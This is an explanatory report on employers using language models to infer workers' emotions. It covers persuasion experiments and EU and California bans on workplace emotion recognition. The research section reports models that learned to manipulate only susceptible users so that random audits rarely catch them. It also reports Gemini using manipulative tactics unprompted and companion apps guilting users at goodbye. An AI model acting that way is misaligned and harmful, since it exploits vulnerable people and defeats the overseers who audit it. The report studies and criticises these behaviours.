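AI has made it much cheaper to search large amounts of text. Desai and colleagues report that it cost $27 to have OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol examine 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words, for signs that AI had written them. If looking for discontent costs the same per word, and each of a company's 1,000 employees writes 1,500 words a day, reading everything would cost $54 a day, or about $12,000 a year. People reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each day's messages, the work of more than 12 full-time employees.

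An employer that has to pay people to read messages will usually do so only when it already suspects somebody. With a language model, it can analyze everyone's messages to find out whom to suspect. It can also reanalyze old messages whenever it has a new question, so employees can't know how a remark they make today might be used as evidence in three years.

This works to some extent even if the readings are poor. Suppose an employer wants to find the 50 most discontented of its 1,000 employees, and the model's scores correlate at only 0.3 with their true discontent. If both follow bell curves, the model's top 50 will include about seven of the 50 most discontented, compared with two or three in a random 50. The other 43 are mistakes, but a manager can closely read the messages of 50 people and could never do that for 1,000. That closer reading may also turn up something to hold against the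 43, as with the flags for disloyalty described earlier.

Employers can ask a model many questions that don't require it to infer feelings, such as who has mentioned a union, a hospital appointment or a recruiter. A keyword search would miss a message like "the thing we talked about at Dana's", but a model that has read the whole thread may understand it. The weak results for inferring emotion in earlier sections don't protect employees from this kind of search.

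### From a profile to a changed decision

Suppose software infers that an employee is worried about money. It writes her a message that exploits the worry, and she agrees to unpaid overtime she would otherwise have refused. The profile caused harm only if the software was right about her worry, the tailored message worked better than a standard one would have, and her decision left her worse off. Experiments have tested each of these conditions, but rarely together.

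Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested advertisements that OpenAI's models had written for particular personalities. The prompts could be as simple as a request for an iPhone ad suited to an enthusiastic extravert. Participants rated the ads and filled in a personality questionnaire. People who scored higher on extraversion or openness tended to prefer the ads written for that trait, but tailoring to agreeableness never worked. Telling participants that AI had written the ads to suit different personalities made no detectable difference, so disclosure alone may not protect people.

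It is less clear that the ads would change what people do. In one study, people were willing to pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted ad for each standard deviation they scored higher on extraversion. In a stricter, preregistered study, 320 people each saw only one version of an ad. They again rated matching ads as more effective, but the effect on what they would pay was close to zero and could easily have been due to chance.

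These studies took people's traits from questionnaires. An employer relying on a model's guesses would get less out of tailoring. If b is the benefit from tailoring to a person's true trait and r is the correlation between the guess and the truth, the expected benefit is roughly

r × b

as long as the errors in the guesses have nothing to do with how people respond. With a correlation of 0.3, the $33 would shrink to about $10.

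### How much personalisation adds

The most striking result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated social and political questions online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

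| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement, compared with a human who had no personal information | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

When GPT-4 with personal information and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which corresponds to an 81.2% increase in the odds. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the information is less certain (p = 0.04). On topics where people held strong opinions, the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over human opponents was not statistically significant.

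A much larger project found that personalisation had little effect on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and the other two also used demographic and political details in training the system. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no version added more than one point.

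Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence helped far more, raising the average shift from 8.3 points with a basic prompt to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A company that wanted to talk its staff out of joining a union might therefore gain more from a chatbot that can produce many plausible claims than from profiles of individual employees.

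The larger study deserves more weight on the average effect because its estimate is far more precise. The two results may also be compatible, since Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of a structured debate, where a profile may have helped it choose its best argument. In a longer conversation, a model without a profile can learn from what the person says. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found no benefit from demographic tailoring in an earlier experiment but thought stronger models or other methods might produce one. Neither the larger study nor Salvi and colleagues' experiment rules out large effects on a few people, since a message that strongly persuades one person in 50 and nobody else would also have a small average effect.

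### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to do this through manipulation, for example by encouraging harmful habits that a user wanted to hear defended. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

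The training rewarded the models for pleasing each user, and recognising susceptible users helped them do so. Nobody had given the models a profile or told them to look for weak points. An auditor who sampled 50 conversations at random from such a system would have about a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. The main weakness is that another language model played the users, and it may have signalled their gullibility more plainly than real people would. The experiment shows that ordinary feedback can teach a model to target people, but it didn't test how well this would work on a company's staff.

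Commercial products have also used emotional pressure without a detailed profile of the user. De Freitas and colleagues (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025) examined how popular companion apps, which simulate friendship or romance, reply when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, so staying longer was not a sign that people liked the conversation.

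The apps did not have to infer users' moods, because users had said they were leaving. A workplace assistant could likewise respond to "I'm logging off" by mentioning how many colleagues are still online.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

AI companies have begun to test models for manipulation before releasing them. The most detailed published example is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, unlike persuasion with honest arguments.

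Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them. In some conversations the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the rest they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus.

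In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. An employer who simply told a model to persuade staff to accept a new contract could therefore get some manipulation without asking for it.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy test, both versions of Gemini changed opinions more than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate made no significant difference. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

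Gemini's influence also varied by topic, and was greatest for investment choices and least for supplements. On supplements, the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues warn that a test in one field or country may not apply to another, so none of these figures can replace a test on employees.

The tests have other limits. The changes in opinion could have come from good arguments as well as manipulative ones. The stakes were small and the harm was fictitious, since real harm would have been unethical. The team also left highly personalised manipulation to future research, so the tests do not show whether inferring an employee's state would make a model more dangerous.

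None of the persuasion experiments described here took place in a workplace, and none gave a model an estimate of a real person's emotion to exploit. Matz, Salvi and Hackenburg, each with different colleagues, used traits, opinions or demographic details that people had stated themselves. Williams and colleagues came closest to testing inference and manipulation together, but with simulated users. Models score highly on emotional intelligence tests, but those tests don't measure whether a model can use what it infers to influence someone.

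Employment could make influence either easier or harder. Participants in an online experiment can ignore a chatbot without consequence, but an employee may worry about what happens if she ignores one that her employer runs, so she may comply without being persuaded. She also has more reason to distrust it than a stranger would.

### Which harms need an accurate inference

Inaccuracy is often the main objection to these systems, but it isn't equally relevant to every harm.

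| Possible harm | Does it need an accurate inference? | Likely effect of better accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The employer discovers a pregnancy or illness that an employee wanted to keep private | Yes | More secrets exposed |
| The employer offers each person the lowest pay they would accept | Only somewhat better than chance | Lower offers, with fewer refusals |
| A manager wrongly treats someone as disloyal | No | Fewer innocent people affected |
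| Staff stop discussing problems in writing | No, they only have to believe that someone may be reading | Little change, or more silence |
| An assistant makes everyone feel guilty about stopping work | No | Possibly little change |

Even if a test shows that software is unreliable about individuals, it could still be useful to an employer in setting pay. An employer that estimates from emails how badly people need their jobs will be wrong about many of them, and some will refuse a low offer and leave. But over thousands of offers, even weak estimates could save the employer money on average, while staff bear some of the harm from its mistakes.

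Better accuracy can also shift a harm from one person to another. Suppose a hospital manager uses a model to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint about staffing. The model names the wrong nurse, and the manager cuts her shifts. A more accurate model would have spared her but exposed the colleague who did complain. That colleague keeps her shifts because of the mistake, though she will probably be more reluctant to report anything again.

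## What laws and company rules permit

Since 2 February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or movements. California has passed a similar ban that starts on 1 January 2027 and covers any kind of data. Neither law exempts accurate systems. The laws differ most over written messages, which only California's covers and which are the easiest material for a manager to analyse with a language model.

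### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, forbids companies from selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the ban is limited to systems that use it because Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data".

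The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the same limit to the ban, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Recital 44, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak, with "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" listed as key shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues applied much the same criteria to faces. The second is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which makes intrusive or discriminatory treatment more dangerous.

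The Commission interprets biometric data to include the way a person types, as well as voice, facial expression, posture, eye movements and heartbeat, but not the words of a written text. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from the rhythm of a writer's keystrokes, but not software that infers it from the wording of an email. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is software that determines the tone of an article, which is less intrusive than scoring colleagues' messages. But the Commission also says more generally that the ban doesn't apply to any system that infers emotions without biometric data.

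It is less clear whether the ban on AI that infers emotions at work covers call transcripts. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025) excludes written content but lists a person's use of language, alongside tone of voice, as a possible source of biometric data. A call-centre system that converts speech to text and scores only the transcript could therefore count as analysing either written content or biometric data. Many systems also score the sound of the agent's voice, and the ban clearly covers those.

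The meaning of "biometric" is also disputed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, biometric data must allow or confirm the identification of a particular person. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, so the Commission applies the ban even to data that could not identify anyone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that, under Recital 14, the Act's definition should be read in the light of the GDPR's. If a court agreed, the ban might not cover software that measures pitch and tempo but cannot recognise the speaker.

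### Smiles, stress and safety

Software may record what a face or voice does as long as it does not infer feelings. The Danish agency gives the example of an invented product, Feelitify HR, which uses cameras in meeting rooms to find employees with low enthusiasm. The ban covers this product, but a system that only counted how often each employee smiled would be legal. By the same logic, a headset that only counted how often a cashier said "thank you" would also be legal.

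Pain and fatigue are physical states, so the ban doesn't cover software that detects when a driver is tired. The Danish agency also classes a high pulse and tense muscles as physical states. An office chair could therefore report its occupant's heart rate, but software that used the heart rate to conclude that the person was stressed would be inferring an emotional state. Garmin's stress score failed at this same step from heart rate to stress.

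The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, as covering certified medical devices for therapy and tools that help, for example, an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions. The exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress, even if a vendor calls it a wellbeing programme. The Commission specifically rules out systems meant to detect burnout or depression at work.

The safety exception covers risks to life and health but not to property, so it does not allow an employer to analyse voices to find a thief. An employer may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals if stress would create a specific danger, but may not then use the data to assess that person's performance.

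The guidelines define "workplace" broadly, to include home offices and video calls. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It doesn't protect customers, so a call centre may analyse a caller's voice for anger but not the agent's. The Commission does allow emotion recognition for an agent's own training, provided that the results never reach the people who make personnel decisions and don't affect the agent's job.

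### Whether the ban covers intentions

The definition in Article 3(39) mentions "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions, and Recital 44 doesn't mention intentions either. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that intentions seem to be outside the ban. It reports that the Dutch data protection authority, however, applies the ban to both emotions and intentions.

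The Commission agrees with the Dutch. It writes that the ban should include systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions, and that both terms have a wide meaning. Its examples are less helpful because nearly all of them concern emotions. One describes software that infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent, which combines an emotion with a prediction about what the student will do.

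The narrower reading fits the ban's wording better, but the broader one fits its purpose, since a system that analyzes faces in video calls for signs that someone plans to resign is at least as intrusive as one that detects boredom. Until a court decides, a cautious employer would assume that the ban covers both kinds of system.

The dispute has little bearing on most of the forecasts described earlier. They used emails, computer logs or personnel records, and the Commission excludes written text from the ban, whether the software infers a mood or a plan. The ban is more likely to cover lie detection. The Danish agency lists analysing a job applicant's face or voice to judge honesty as an example of a banned use, although honesty is not obviously an emotion or an intention. On that view, voice-based lie detectors are illegal in European job interviews, however accurate they are.

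### Emotion recognition outside the ban

Systems that infer emotions from biometric data in other settings, such as the call-centre software that analyses customers, are legal but count as high-risk. They will have to meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight, and the Act also has transparency rules for their use. Many systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers also count as high-risk, whatever data they use. A tool that scores staff messages can therefore fall outside the ban and still have to meet these requirements.

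Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026) reported in June that the European Parliament had postponed when important parts of the Act take effect. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have moved the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Such a delay gives vendors of customer-facing systems more time but doesn't suspend the workplace ban, which was already in force.

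Other parts of the Act may apply to what an employer does with an inference. One article bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability, including a difficult economic situation, to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover the message in the earlier example, which exploited an employee's money worries, but it would be hard to prove that the tailoring changed her decision.

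### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. Its central provision, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using an AI-based workplace surveillance tool on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also bars them from using such a tool to collect neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system.

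The Californian ban covers text that the European one leaves out, such as chat messages and emails. The Californian provision doesn't mention biometric data, and the law defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects, or helps to collect, employees' data, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour by means other than a person's direct observation.

In other respects it is narrower. It protects "employees", whereas an earlier version protected "workers", including independent contractors. It also appears not to protect job applicants, so a Californian company could apparently still use software that infers emotions in recorded interviews, which the Commission considers illegal in Europe. It does not mention intentions.

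The law's wording on safety is unclear. The law does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever the purpose is safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *California passes AB 1883* (2026), reads it as allowing safety tools only if they don't do what the ban forbids. Legislators removed an explicit statement of that condition from an earlier version of the bill, which gives employers an argument for the first reading.

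A separate exemption covers developing aircraft for the national airspace and products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. A defence contractor therefore can't claim the exemption for its whole workforce just because it has federal customers.

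The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, and Barnes & Thornburg point out that the total depends on how violations are counted. Suppose a company scores 1,000 employees on each of 250 working days. The maximum would be $500 if the whole programme counts as one violation, $500,000 if each employee counts as one, and $125 million if each daily score does. The AI Act's maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

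### What legislators removed

AB 1883 began as a much broader bill. *AB 1883* (2026), an April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's targets as "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices". At that stage the bill would also have banned employers from using surveillance tools to infer whether workers were engaging in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. Its author, Isaac Bryan, said it would stop employers from inferring how likely workers were to unionise or report violations.

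Local governments that opposed the bill argued this provision was too vague. Chat services, identity badges and security cameras collect information that might reveal protected activity, even if nobody intends to use it that way, and they feared a court would ban the tools themselves. The committee thought its amendments had dealt with many of these concerns, because the bill now restricted particular uses instead of whole technologies.

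The provision survived into the version of 18 May, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), but not into the final law. Legislators also dropped:

- a ban on drawing inferences from how a person walks;
- a ban on inferring protected characteristics such as religion or disability;
- a ban on using facial recognition to make inferences for discipline or dismissal;
- workers' right to sue.

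The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the Senate Appropriations Committee removed the right to sue from the bill. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a worker who suspects a violation mainly depends on an official taking up the case. One sentence in the final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, and lawyers may dispute its effect.

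Without the provision on protected activity, AB 1883 doesn't ban forecasts like the Whole Foods heat map, because a prediction that a store will unionise is not an inference about an individual's emotional state. The ban would be more likely to apply if the forecast relied on software that scored individual workers for anger or low morale. Other labour laws may still limit what employers do with such forecasts. AB 1883 also doesn't restrict ordinary productivity scores, including those that employees accused Meta of using to choose people for layoffs.

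Another late change limited the final ban to using a tool to infer emotions. An earlier version banned AI surveillance tools that were "capable of" this, which could have caught any tool containing a general-purpose language model. The change spares companies that use a language model to summarise meetings, but officials will have to find out what somebody asked the model to do.

### One chat tool under both laws

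Suppose a company uses a language model to read all its employees' office chat messages and give each person a weekly frustration score from 0 to 100, which managers can see.

By the European Commission's reading, the system falls outside the EU ban because it analyses only words, even though it uses AI to infer an emotion at work. The ban would apply if the company added typing speed to improve the score. In California, the company would be breaking the law from January 2027, because the system collects employees' communications and infers individuals' emotional states.

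| What the company does | EU ban, as the Commission reads it | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores employees' chat messages for frustration | Outside | Covered |
| Adds typing rhythm to the score | Covered | Covered |
| Scores the tone of agents' voices | Covered | Covered |
| Scores job applicants' faces in interviews | Covered | Apparently outside |
| Lists the topics staff complain about, without inferring feelings | Outside | Outside |
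| Predicts from emails who will support a union | Outside | Outside, unless it infers emotions |

The Californian version would probably still be illegal if the software scored each individual but showed managers only a team average. The case of a manager who pastes three messages into a chatbot is less certain, because the chatbot makes the inference but the chat service collected the messages. A court might have to decide whether the two together are a surveillance tool.

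An Italian decision shows that the tool could also face legal problems in Europe. Myndoor, a company near Milan, sells a plug-in that estimates stress from the text of messages in Slack and Microsoft Teams. Workers choose whether to switch it on, and employers can't see individual results. But employers could ask for a weekly report on average stress if at least ten workers were using the plug-in.

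Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, objected to that report. In its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), it concluded that employers are not allowed to know employees' emotional state, including stress. It relied on a provision of Italian data protection law that refers to the Workers' Statute of 1970, which forbids employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job.

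The authority also cited the AI Act's ban, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines because the plug-in analyses only text. But the provisions behind the formal warning, listed in PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026), come from the GDPR and the Italian code, so the warning doesn't depend on treating written words as biometric data.

The authority did not fine Myndoor, because only one company had ever received a report and there was too little evidence of an actual violation. It was concerned that future customers might identify people from an average, even if the average covered at least ten people. An Italian employer who saw individual frustration scores would be in a much weaker legal position than Myndoor's customer.

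### Enforcement so far

European regulators acted against emotion recognition at work before the AI Act existed. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls with customers. It found that the system breached several GDPR principles and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority required a separate weighing of interests for employees because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. It ruled against the bank even though it did not treat the voice data as biometric data under the GDPR. The case therefore matters for text analysis too. The GDPR applies to any personal data, so an employer whose system falls outside the AI Act's ban still needs a justification under the GDPR for inferring people's feelings.

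Denmark has begun enforcing the ban through its Agency for Digital Government. In September 2026 the agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Completing an inspection does not mean that the agency found a violation. Telemarketing is a sensible place to start, because companies there often record calls, and a vendor can offer one product that analyzes the voices of both the customer and the agent.

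A manager's use of a chatbot to assess workers is harder for inspectors to detect than a voice-analysis product, which has a name, a manual and a screen that shows its scores. The manager's question may leave no trace except in the chatbot's records, so inspectors would need access to those records or a complaint from someone who knew about the question.

### What AI companies forbid

Companies that supply language models have their own rules, some of them stricter than the EU's ban. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. The wording resembles Article 5(1)(f) but isn't limited to biometric data. A manager in Paris who asks ChatGPT whether a colleague's messages sound frustrated may therefore breach OpenAI's terms without violating the EU's ban.

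Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions in any setting, not just at work, with the same two exceptions. It also forbids tracking a person's emotional state without consent. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy has no specific rule on emotions at work. It forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but leaves open whether an employee who could lose her job for refusing has really consented.

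These policies are contract terms, so the usual penalty for breaking them is losing access to the model. They are hard to enforce against individual questions, because "Does this message sound annoyed?" could come from a manager assessing an employee or from an employee worried about having offended a friend. A company that sends thousands of staff messages a day with the same scoring instructions is easier to spot. If an employer runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, no supplier monitors how it is used.

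### Accuracy and power as grounds for a ban

Lawmakers defended both bans partly by arguing that the technology doesn't work. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page summary from the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, states flatly that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data. This justification may not last. Language models already estimate how pleasant someone's experience was far better than methods that counted words, and a vendor may show that its software agrees closely with what workers report. The law would still forbid the product in Europe if it used voices or faces, but the Commission has to review the list of banned practices every year, and the vendor would have a good case for removing this one.

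The limits of the European ban suggest that accuracy was only part of the reason for it. The ban protects agents but not customers, although software that misreads an agent's voice presumably misreads a customer's too. It also allows medical and safety uses, where mistakes could be more serious. Unequal power between employers and workers explains these choices much better. A customer can usually hang up or go elsewhere, but an employee who objects to being analysed risks her income and may never learn what score influenced her boss.

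The EU's ban leaves out text, and unequal power doesn't explain why, because an employer has the same power over an employee whether it analyses her voice or her messages. The evidence on text also isn't strong enough to justify trusting text analysis while banning voice analysis. A language model can infer things from months of messages that the writer never chose to disclose, even though people choose their words and can't fully control their voices. California's law is more consistent in how it treats text and voice, but it leaves out job applicants, who have even less power than employees.

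Employers' power over workers can't by itself be a reason to ban every kind of observation, because managers have always guessed at their employees' moods and employers may lawfully time calls and count sales. Since 1970, Italian law has also required that the information be relevant to the job. Under that test, an employer may know how many calls an agent answered but not how sad she was while answering them, however accurately her sadness could be measured.

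Defenders of the technology have a stronger argument that, if software could detect burnout early, a ban might leave some people without help. But that help doesn't require the employer to see the result. The Italian authority accepted that workers could choose to use Myndoor for themselves and objected only to what employers might learn, and the Commission allows emotion recognition in training on a similar condition. Under such rules, a vendor with an accurate product could still sell it to companies for their staff's own use.

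More accurate software would therefore misjudge fewer employees but expose more of them, as in the earlier example of the anonymous complaint. That would weaken the case for a ban based on error and strengthen the case based on power. Lawmakers who accept the argument from power have reason to extend the European ban to written messages before the software improves, and to reconsider the provision on union organising that California dropped.
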